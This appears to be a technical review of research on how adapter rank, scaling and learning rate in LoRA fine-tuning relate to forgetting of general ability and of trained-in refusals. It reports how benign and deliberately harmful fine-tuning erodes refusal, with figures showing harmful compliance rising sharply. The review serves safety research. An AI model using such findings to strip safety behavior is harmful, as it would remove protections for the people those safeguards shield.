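# How Adapter Rank and Update Geometry Affect the Forgetting of Safety Behavior in Fine-Tuned Language Models

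## Low-rank adapters, weight updates and the loss of safety behavior

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task, style or customer. Developers have already trained many of these models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that refusal even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. How much it weakens depends partly on the data, and may also depend on the form of the change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that takes relatively little compute, lets each weight matrix change in only a small number of directions. It is not obvious whether this restriction protects safety behavior, endangers it or makes no difference.

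### How developers train refusal into a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large body of text, which gives it linguistic competence and world knowledge. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) explains that the model needs a further phase, post-training, to follow instructions and behave helpfully and harmlessly.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a three-stage process. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps its output close to that of a reference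 model. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training data can include refusals as example answers that decline a harmful request, or as the preferred answers in preference pairs.

The training recipe for the open model Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, and was 3.9% for the final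 Instruct model. By contrast, the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows refusal improving at the DPO step on a different test, WildGuard-Test, from 98.8 to 99.8. These changes are small, but whether safety appears to improve or worsen can depend on the test.

Commercial models are trained in the same order. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was pretrained on large datasets and then given "substantial post-training" to align it with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Models therefore learn to refuse mostly in post-training, which modifies weights already set by pretraining, and further training can modify the same weights again.

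### The finding of 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning weakens the safety behavior of aligned models. OpenAI had recently begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released the weights of Llama 2. The team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

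They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary public datasets. Alpaca is a collection of instructions with machine-written answers, Dolly a similar one by employees of the company Databricks, and LLaVA-Instruct a set of conversations about images. The team had removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly beforehand. One pass through the data had these effects:

| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness score, before and after | Harmfulness rate, before and after |
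|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful data did far more damage than benign data, with 100 harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. The effect of benign data is smaller, but it affects users who don't intend it and may not think to check for it. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness, but they tested neither explanation.

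Training settings mattered too. In full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on Alpaca, where every weight may change, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 34.2%. The same paper's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning on Alpaca provides almost no evidence about the effect of low rank, because the two runs used different settings. LoRA reached a harmfulness score of 2.18, against 1.79 for full fine-tuning, but it used a higher learning rate and batches of 16 examples rather than 128. Full fine-tuning with batches of 16, still at its own lower learning rate, also scored 2.18.

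Three years later, the basic finding has held up, and there is more detail about when it applies. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on benign data, producing 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Instruction-style data such as Alpaca caused most of the loss of refusal. Math word problems and medical questions mostly had little effect, though the math problems weakened refusal in one model. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did, the reverse of the 2023 result, but the two methods again used different learning rates.

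Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's internal states at the end of the request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The usual term "safety forgetting" can therefore mislead, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests may still have the information it would need to refuse them.

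### What an adapter changes

Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced LoRA in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to fine-tune very large models without storing a complete new copy for each task. Take one weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the scaled product of two smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. An input of n numbers passes through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then through B, which expands those into m numbers. The model multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to W's output. A determines which features of the input the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds to the output. Because everything passes through only r numbers, the adapter can change W in at most r independent directions, and r is called the adapter's rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their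 product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

Alpha (α) scales the product of A and B, and the learning rate sets how far A and B move at each training step. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, a standard optimizer, tuning alpha is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, given a suitable starting scale. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so a larger alpha leaves the movement of B's entries about the same but increases its effect on W′.

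Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 entries of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4096 entries each, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters, or about 0.8% as many. At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many trainable parameters as the matrix, but its update could still span at most 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Because LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by α/r, raising the rank with α fixed weakens the adapter. With α = 16, the multiplier falls from 1 at rank 16 to 1/16 at rank 256. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, proved that this slows learning at high rank and proposed α/√r instead. In the first step of plain gradient descent, the multiplier scales both the gradient that reaches B and the adapter's output, while the product BA sums over r terms. The output is therefore proportional to r times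 the multiplier squared, which is α²/r with the original scaling and α² at every rank with α/√r.

In a test on Llama 2 with ranks from 4 to 2,048, adapters scaled by α/r all ended at about the same training loss, while with α/√r, higher ranks learned better. Kalajdzievski concludes that the α/r scaling may partly explain the belief, which goes back to the original LoRA paper, that very low ranks suffice. In studies of forgetting, varying rank at fixed α also varies the adapter's strength, by an amount that depends on the scaling convention. A high-rank adapter may therefore forget less under α/r only because it learned less.

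### Size and spread

An adapter's rank only limits how many directions its update (the weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before) can use. It doesn't determine how large the update is or how evenly its strength is spread over the directions it uses. Singular value decomposition describes both. It breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number and outputs the result along one output direction. The directions are called singular vectors, and the numbers are called singular values. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, largest first. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero.

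A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix can stretch an input of length 1. The Frobenius norm measures overall size and is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Two weight updates with the same Frobenius norm can differ greatly in how much they change the output for a particular input. Suppose both have norm 4. One is concentrated in a single direction, so its only nonzero singular value is 4. The other is spread evenly over 400 directions, each with a singular value of 0.2, since 400 × 0.2² = 4². An input of length 1 along the concentrated update's direction changes the output by 4, while the spread update changes it by at most 0.2 for any input of length 1. Averaged over random inputs of length 1, however, both updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix change the output by a root-mean-square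 amount of 4/√4096, or about 0.06. A researcher would therefore report the two updates as equal in size using only the Frobenius norm, but the first as 20 times larger using only the spectral norm.

Rank limits how evenly an update can spread. A rank-16 adapter with Frobenius norm 4 must have a top singular value of at least 4/√16 = 1, five times that of an update with the same norm spread evenly over 400 directions. In full fine-tuning, only the size of the matrix sets this limit. Even so, a full or high-rank update may still concentrate its strength in a few directions. A concentrated update can give the fine-tuned matrix a strong new direction unlike any of the original ones, which *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls an intruder dimension.

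### Two kinds of forgetting

General forgetting is the loss of ability outside the fine-tuning task. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it in Llama 2 as the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and science questions, and in the smaller model RoBERTa as the prediction loss on a sample of its pretraining text. Benchmark scores can hide changes in a model's individual answers. When Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenOrca, an instruction dataset, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. It had lost some correct answers and gained others. He therefore preferred to score the fine-tuned model by how well it predicts the original model's output, a measure that reflects any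 drift, including improvements.

Safety forgetting is the loss of trained-in safety behavior. Researchers measure it by giving the model harmful requests and either counting refusals or having a judge model label or rate the answers, as in the harmfulness score. An answer can be harmless without being a refusal, for example when the model explains the dangers of an unsafe request and gives nothing usable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, applied one judge of compliance and one of harmfulness to the same Alpaca-trained models and found that the two judges' results did not match. Judge models also make errors on the incoherent answers that fine-tuned models sometimes give.

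Kalajdzievski measured both general forgetting and the loss of safety behavior in the same models. He trained one rank-8 adapter on recent news articles and another on OpenOrca. The news adapter did more damage on the science questions, but the OpenOrca adapter did more damage to refusals. Out of 50 harmful instructions, the original model refused 32, the news version 24 and the OpenOrca version 16. Fifty hand-read answers per model is a small test, but it is reason to be wary of treating a result about general forgetting as a result about safety.

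### The questions at issue

One open question is whether the geometry of an update, meaning its rank, size and spectrum, governs general forgetting once researchers control for learning rate and scaling. This should be the easiest question to answer, because most of the geometric measurements concern general forgetting. Another is whether the same geometry governs the loss of refusals. It might not, given how differently the news and OpenOrca adapters behaved.

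Adapters may overwrite the directions in weight space that safety depends on, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would be surprising. Suppose safety depends on d sensitive directions among the n dimensions of a model's weights. A random update would put only about d/n of its squared length into those directions, a tiny fraction when n is in the billions and d is small. A model fine-tuned on recipes or homework should therefore keep its refusals almost intact. If harmless training does weaken refusals, either safety depends on more directions than assumed, or something steers the updates toward those few directions.

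## How rank and learning rate affect the loss of general ability

Researchers can easily measure general ability on standard benchmarks, so most experiments on adapter settings measure general forgetting, not the loss of refusals. In the best-known comparison, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a base model with no refusal training, on programming and on mathematics. In continued pretraining, the model read up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction fine-tuning, it made up to 16 passes through a set of questions and answers, which contained 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math.

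The adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256 and modified every attention and feedforward matrix. Setting α = 2r kept the multiplier α/r at 2 for all ranks. The team measured learning with HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). They measured forgetting with the average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense and science knowledge. In the table, a higher general score means less forgetting. The task scores are the best that full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA reached.

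| Training | General score, full fine-tuning | General score, LoRA | Task score, full fine-tuning | Task score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) | 0.263 | 0.224 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Math, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| Math, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) | 0.642 | 0.634 |

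After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 model scored 7 points higher on the general benchmarks than the fully fine-tuned one. Training on math caused almost equal forgetting with the two methods. Higher ranks caused more forgetting than lower ranks, and Biderman and colleagues concluded that rank controls the extent of forgetting.

### Do adapters forget less because they learn less?

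A model whose weights barely change forgets little but also learns little. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best adapter scored 0.224 on HumanEval, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion. The 7-point difference in general ability is therefore between a fully fine-tuned model and an adapter-trained model that had learned less.

Biderman and colleagues plotted forgetting against learning for every training duration. Adapters had an advantage on code. With instruction data, the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning forgot more at any given HumanEval score. Adapters had no such advantage on math. In continued pretraining, the two methods' curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning reached much higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more. With instruction data, full fine-tuning had a slightly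 better trade-off.

Low rank can limit learning. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA on multi-step procedures in three domains, at every rank up to 128. In one fully fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, the best rank-128 approximation of the update would capture only 42.5% of its squared Frobenius norm. A rank-128 adapter can't reproduce that update, but it might still learn the task through a different one.

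Kalajdzievski gave the objection its most exact form in his 2024 paper on forgetting. He trained Llama 2 chat adapters at six ranks from 8 to 256 and measured how far their predictions on Wikipedia text drifted from the original model's. A straight line fitted the results:

forgetting ≈ s − c × fine-tuning loss

The slope c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for news articles, so lowering the loss on OpenOrca by 0.1 came with about 0.17 more forgetting, largely regardless of rank. The line explained 94.5% of the variance on OpenOrca and 97.4% on news. A more flexible formula, based on the number of trained parameters and training steps, raised those figures only to 96.0% and 97.7%. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor changing the rank avoids forgetting at a given level of task performance.

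This is good evidence that rank acts mainly through learning, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the points come from successive moments in the same training runs, during which loss falls and drift grows together. A line through such points will fit well even if rank has a moderate effect of its own. When Kalajdzievski extrapolated to very different numbers of parameters and to other fine-tuning methods, the line tended to underestimate forgetting. He counted refusals only for rank-8 adapters, so the count can't show whether refusals follow the same law.

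### Equal learning with unequal forgetting

Other experiments have shown that a model can learn less and still forget more, without a change in rank. Qu, Huang and Horvath (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026) compared Adam with Muon, an optimizer that gives every direction in a training step nearly the same strength. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on math problems and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. With full fine-tuning, Muon reached 57.4% on GSM8K, against 61.7% for Adam. General accuracy fell from 63.5% before training to 55.4% with Muon and 56.8% with Adam.

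Its weights had also moved 2.4 times as far from their original values, which suggests that the size of the update matters, but size can't be the whole explanation. With rank-8 adapters, both optimizers reached 59.6% on GSM8K. General accuracy was slightly lower with Muon than with Adam (56.9% against 57.7%), even though Muon moved the weights a little less.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the loss of general ability while keeping target-task performance comparable, though it doesn't eliminate the loss in every case. This contradicts a strict reading of Kalajdzievski's law, whose data came from runs that varied rank and training length.

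Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, held rank at 16 and changed which adapter weights could move freely. Their method, LaLoRA, first estimates how much each entry of A and B matters to general ability. It does so with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output distribution changes when a weight moves. In practice, this means running a few batches of general text through the model and summing the squared gradients. Fine-tuning then minimizes

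task loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where wᵢ is an adapter weight, wᵢ⁰ its starting value, Fᵢ its estimated importance and λ the strength of the penalty. Weights with high Fᵢ stay close to where they started, and the others do most of the learning.

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with three random seeds. Plain LoRA ended with 60.9% general accuracy and 24.8% on GSM8K. LaLoRA, set to favor retention, ended with 64.9% and 24.0%. The difference on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between seeds, so LaLoRA retained 4 more points of general accuracy with little or no loss of GSM8K accuracy.

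Sliwa and colleagues also tried a uniform penalty, which holds back all adapter weights equally. At a moderate strength, it achieved more than half of LaLoRA's gain in general accuracy over plain LoRA, reaching 63.3% with the same GSM8K score as plain LoRA (24.8%). Increasing its strength raised general accuracy to 65.7% but cut the GSM8K score to 18.4%, a drop that LaLoRA mostly avoided. Estimating which weights are important therefore seems to help, but by less than the comparison with plain LoRA suggests.

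The data for estimating importance came from the same three benchmarks used to measure forgetting. Even so, estimating importance from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three, so the benefit extends at least somewhat beyond the data used for the estimate.

### The angle between tasks

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that forgetting depends on the relation between the old and new tasks, and hardly on rank. In these experiments a model learns several tasks in sequence, and forgetting is the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. Training on each task pushes the weights in certain directions, which together span the task's gradient subspace. The minimum principal angle θ between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. It is 0° if they share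 a direction and 90° if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Steele's proposed law is

forgetting = a(1 − cos²θ) + b

with a and b fitted to the data.

Rank doesn't appear in the formula because Steele assumes that an adapter's effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of its strength, stays near 1 whatever its nominal rank. If one direction carries nearly all the strength, adding fifteen more changes little. Steele doesn't prove this assumption, but observed that the gradients of rank-16 adapters had a mean effective rank of 1.3.

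Other measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, report that LoRA updates often have a stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm) far below the nominal rank. But Qu and colleagues found stable ranks of about 3 to 5 in the A and B matrices of rank-8 adapters trained with Adam on Llama 2. These studies measured different matrices in different ways, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results make it doubtful that the effective rank is always near 1.

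Steele tested the claim about rank on real tasks with ranks 4, 8 and 16:

| Test | Forgetting at rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language tasks (RoBERTa) | 8.8% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Ten image tasks (a vision transformer) | 8.6% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 18.5% |

Steele calls this approximate rank invariance. The label fits the image tasks only loosely, since forgetting there was over 50% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. The test also covers only a fourfold range of ranks, with three to five random seeds each, and Steele acknowledges that rank may still have moderate effects. In a synthetic test, variation was just 0.8% across ranks 1 to 32, but Steele generated the gradient matrices for that test with chosen angles.

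The evidence about the angle is weaker still. In the fitted law, forgetting increases as the subspaces separate. One would expect the opposite, because for a small update, the change in the old task's loss is approximately the dot product of that task's gradient with the update, plus a curvature term, and the dot product is zero when the gradient and update are perpendicular. Steele's explanation is that the more distinct tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget, so the angle is partly a proxy for how easily a task is forgotten.

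On the image tasks, the simple correlation across pairs of tasks was −0.51, contrary to the law, and a positive relation appeared only when Steele analyzed the layers separately. Steele estimates that with so few pairs, a correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

To reconcile rank invariance with the results of Biderman and colleagues, Steele proposes that rank matters when tasks are similar, as Steele considers instruction-tuning tasks to be, but not when they are very different. That is possible, but the way the two experiments scaled their adapters offers a simpler explanation.

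### The best learning rate changes with rank

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the learning rate should change with rank. Consider an adapter with the usual start, random A and zero B. Adam moves each entry of A and B by roughly the learning rate η at every step. Each of the adapter's outputs is a sum of r products, each combining an entry of B with one of the r numbers that A produces. In a wide layer, the movement of A soon dominates those r numbers, so they grow with η as well. The change in output per step is then proportional to

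multiplier × r × n × η²

where n is the layer's width. Learning stalls if this quantity is too small and becomes unstable if it is too large. To hold it steady, η must be proportional to 1/√(multiplier × r × n). For a given model, there are three common cases:

- With a constant multiplier, as when α = 2r, the best learning rate falls as 1/√r. Four times the rank calls for half the learning rate.
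- With a multiplier of α/√r and α fixed, it falls more slowly, as r^(−1/4).
- With a multiplier of α/r and α fixed, it stays the same at every rank.

The derivation uses a simplified version of Adam and assumes very large widths and ranks. Even so, when Chen and colleagues trained real models, including Llama-3.2-1B, the best learning rates broadly followed the rules. With α/r scaling, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. The researchers chose these rates based on training loss and task performance, and did not look for the rate that minimizes forgetting.

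In an independent check, Qu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately at nine ranks from 2 to 512, with α = 2r. The table lists their best rates for Adam beside the rates given by a 1/√r rule that starts from the rank-2 value, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | 1/√r rule | Best rate, math | Best rate, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 128 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 |
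| 512 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

On math, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 14, from 10⁻³ at rank 2 to 7 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 512. The rule predicts a factor of 16. On code, the best rate fell by a factor of 10. The highest rate tested was 10⁻³, so the best rate at rank 2 could be higher and the decline steeper.

A rank sweep at one learning rate therefore also varies how well each run is tuned. If the multiplier is constant, a learning rate that suits rank 2 is about 14 times too high at rank 512, and the large updates may damage general ability without improving task performance. A learning rate that suits rank 512 would undertrain the rank-2 adapter, which would learn little and forget little. In both cases forgetting rises with rank, even if rank has no effect of its own.

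A poorly chosen learning rate can easily produce differences as large as those that researchers attribute to rank. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA's average score rose from 55.2 at the lowest learning rate to 79.7 at 10⁻⁴. *Merge before Forget* (2025) trained one Llama 2 chat adapter on several tasks in sequence. A rate of 10⁻⁴ worked best. At 10⁻³, the average score was only 8.6, and one of three task orders scored zero. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten LoRA methods under a common protocol and traced much of the apparent progress over plain LoRA to badly chosen learning rates. Comparisons with full fine-tuning have the same problem, since LoRA typically needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher.

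This confound affects the interpretation of the rank sweeps. Qu and colleagues' sweep for forgetting used the same learning rate at every rank, and with Adam, forgetting rose steadily as rank increased. If they again set α = 2r, the adapter's effect per step grew in proportion to its rank, so the sweep can't separate rank from update strength. Steele also used one learning rate per benchmark but fixed α at 16. Under the usual α/r scaling, the multiplier would fall from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16, and the effect per step would stay about constant. The difference in scaling alone would therefore lead us to expect the observed results, with forgetting rising in Qu and colleagues' sweep and staying nearly flat in Steele's, even without a difference in angles. Running both scalings on the same tasks would test this explanation.

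Biderman and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because they swept learning rates exhaustively for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. But they describe one sweep per method rather than one per rank, and with the constant multiplier they used, each rank needs its own learning rate. Their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is therefore more reliable than their ordering of the ranks.

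### Which comparisons held learning equal

Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank prevents a poorly chosen rate from distorting the comparison, but well-tuned adapters of different ranks still learn different amounts. A fair test of rank therefore also needs to compare adapters that perform equally well on the task.

| Comparison | What varied | Equal task performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Full fine-tuning or LoRA at ranks 16 to 256 | Only with instruction data, at the higher ranks |
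| Kalajdzievski | Rank, 8 to 256 | Yes, by comparing runs at the same fine-tuning loss |
| Sliwa and colleagues | Penalty on weight movement, at rank 16 | Nearly |
| Qu and colleagues, optimizers | Adam or Muon, at rank 8 | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues, rank sweep | Rank, at one learning rate | No |
| Steele | Rank, 4 to 16 | No |

On Steele's language tasks, the rank-16 adapters forgot more than the rank-4 adapters but still finished with higher average accuracy, 70.2% against 63.9%. They must have learned the tasks better to begin with and so had more accuracy to lose.

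Kalajdzievski's experiment comes closest to isolating rank. He used α/√r scaling, with which the best learning rate would fall only 2.4-fold between ranks 8 and 256 under Chen and colleagues' rule. At equal loss, rank made little difference to forgetting. Together with the results at fixed rank, this suggests that a higher rank increases general forgetting mainly by allowing a stronger update and more learning. Any further effect of rank is probably modest and may differ between tasks. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) swept rank on question-answering datasets and found that forgetting depended on the task. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on some datasets and beat it on others, particularly on reasoning tasks at specific ranks.

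How evenly an update spreads across directions may also matter. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) tests a training penalty that spreads an adapter's strength over more directions. In one set of runs, a weak penalty more than doubled the effective rank and slightly lowered all three reported perplexities (a measure of prediction error on text). A penalty 100 times stronger lowered two of them further but raised the third from 16.8 to 20.1. Spreading an update can therefore reduce forgetting up to a point. An update concentrated in fewer directions can produce the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues described. In their RoBERTa experiments, these became more common at higher learning rates.

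## When an adapter adds new dominant directions to a weight matrix

An adapter can strengthen, weaken or slightly turn the directions that a weight matrix already has. It can also add an intruder dimension, a strong direction that resembles none of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions correlate closely with general forgetting, and that shrinking them after training restores some of what the model lost.

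### How to find an intruder

The detection algorithm compares a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of both matrices.
2. Take the output directions (left singular vectors) of the fine-tuned matrix that have the largest singular values, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the original matrix by cosine similarity, ignoring the sign. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
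4. If even the highest of these similarities is below a chosen cutoff, count the direction as an intruder.
5. Repeat for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

A direction can be unlike every original direction, even though the originals together span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of many of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each. With a cutoff of 0.5, a direction is an intruder if every original direction accounts for less than a quarter of its squared length.

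Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object in *VeFA* that these similarities depend on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Reordering the units, along with the matching rows and columns of the neighboring matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged but can lower the similarities. This matters little for fine-tuning, which starts from the original weights and is unlikely to reorder the units.

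Wang and colleagues' alternative definition keeps only the original directions that hold most of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, and counts a new direction as an intruder if very little of it lies in the space those directions span. The two definitions differ most on mixtures of the original directions. An equal mixture of 100 strong original directions has a similarity of 0.1 with each, so Shuttleworth and colleagues would count it as an intruder. Wang and colleagues would not, because it lies entirely within the space spanned by the directions they keep.

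### Which settings produce intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and math. They also trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks. They found intruders in Llama 2 adapters with ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa adapters with ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the top ten directions, even with similarity cutoffs of 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on math had no intruders, and its similarities to the original matrix closely resembled those of full fine-tuning.

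Full fine-tuning does not always produce fewer intruders than LoRA. In Llama 2 fine-tuned on code, the two methods produced about as many when the count included directions weaker than the top ten. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and its variants on an image classifier, ViT-Base, and full fine-tuning was among the methods that produced the most intruders.

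Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the effect of α by training RoBERTa adapters with α = 2r and with α fixed at 8. The two settings reached equivalent accuracy on the tasks. With α = 8, adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions, and the high-rank adapters forgot much more than with α = 2r. Their updates were also concentrated in fewer directions. On one task, a rank-768 adapter's update had an effective rank above 100 with α = 2r but below 50 with α = 8, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning.

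High-rank adapters may have had fewer intruders with α = 2r because their updates were weaker, so the result doesn't establish that high rank prevents intruders as long as alpha rises with it. In the α = 2r runs, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of alpha and the learning rate constant. The learning rate therefore fell 16-fold, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 4 to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 64, while Chen and colleagues' rule calls for a 4-fold reduction. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the rank-64 adapter changed the layer's output only a sixteenth as much per step as the rank-4 adapter. If the α = 8 runs used the same product, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ at every rank, and the change per step was also the same across ranks.

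Results from Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, support this explanation. They trained adapters on math with α = 2r but with the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, at every rank. In Mistral-7B, intruders became more common as rank increased:

| Rank | Share of weight matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 8 | 49% |
| 32 | 61% |
| 64 | 66% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 91% |

The learning rate had an even larger effect. At rank 256, the share rose from 0% at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 100% at 8 × 10⁻⁴. Replacing the multiplier α/r with the larger α/√r at rank 64 raised the share from 66% to 96% in Mistral and from 1% to 66% in Qwen2.5-7B. Low rank makes intruders possible by concentrating the update, but within the usual range of ranks, its strength matters more.

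How often intruders appear also depends on the original model. With the same settings at rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in 91% of Mistral's matrices, between 8% and 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B.

### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, at several learning rates. After each pass through the data, they counted intruders and measured forgetting as the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with this loss. It did not correlate significantly with MNLI accuracy, so having more intruders brought no clear benefit. In Llama 2, the correlation between intruders and forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

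At the higher learning rates, the adapters forgot more than full fine-tuning did, although in these experiments they generally forgot less at equal task accuracy. Intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting, since the fully fine-tuned models generally forgot more despite having almost no intruders in their top directions.

Even in adapters, the correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting. Like the points behind Kalajdzievski's law, many of the measurements come from successive stages of the same training runs. A higher learning rate also enlarges the whole update, not just the part that forms an intruder.

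To test causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders after training. In each weight matrix that had any, they took the strongest one, with singular value σ, output direction u and input direction v, and replaced the fine-tuned matrix W′ with

W′ − (1 − λ) σuvᵀ

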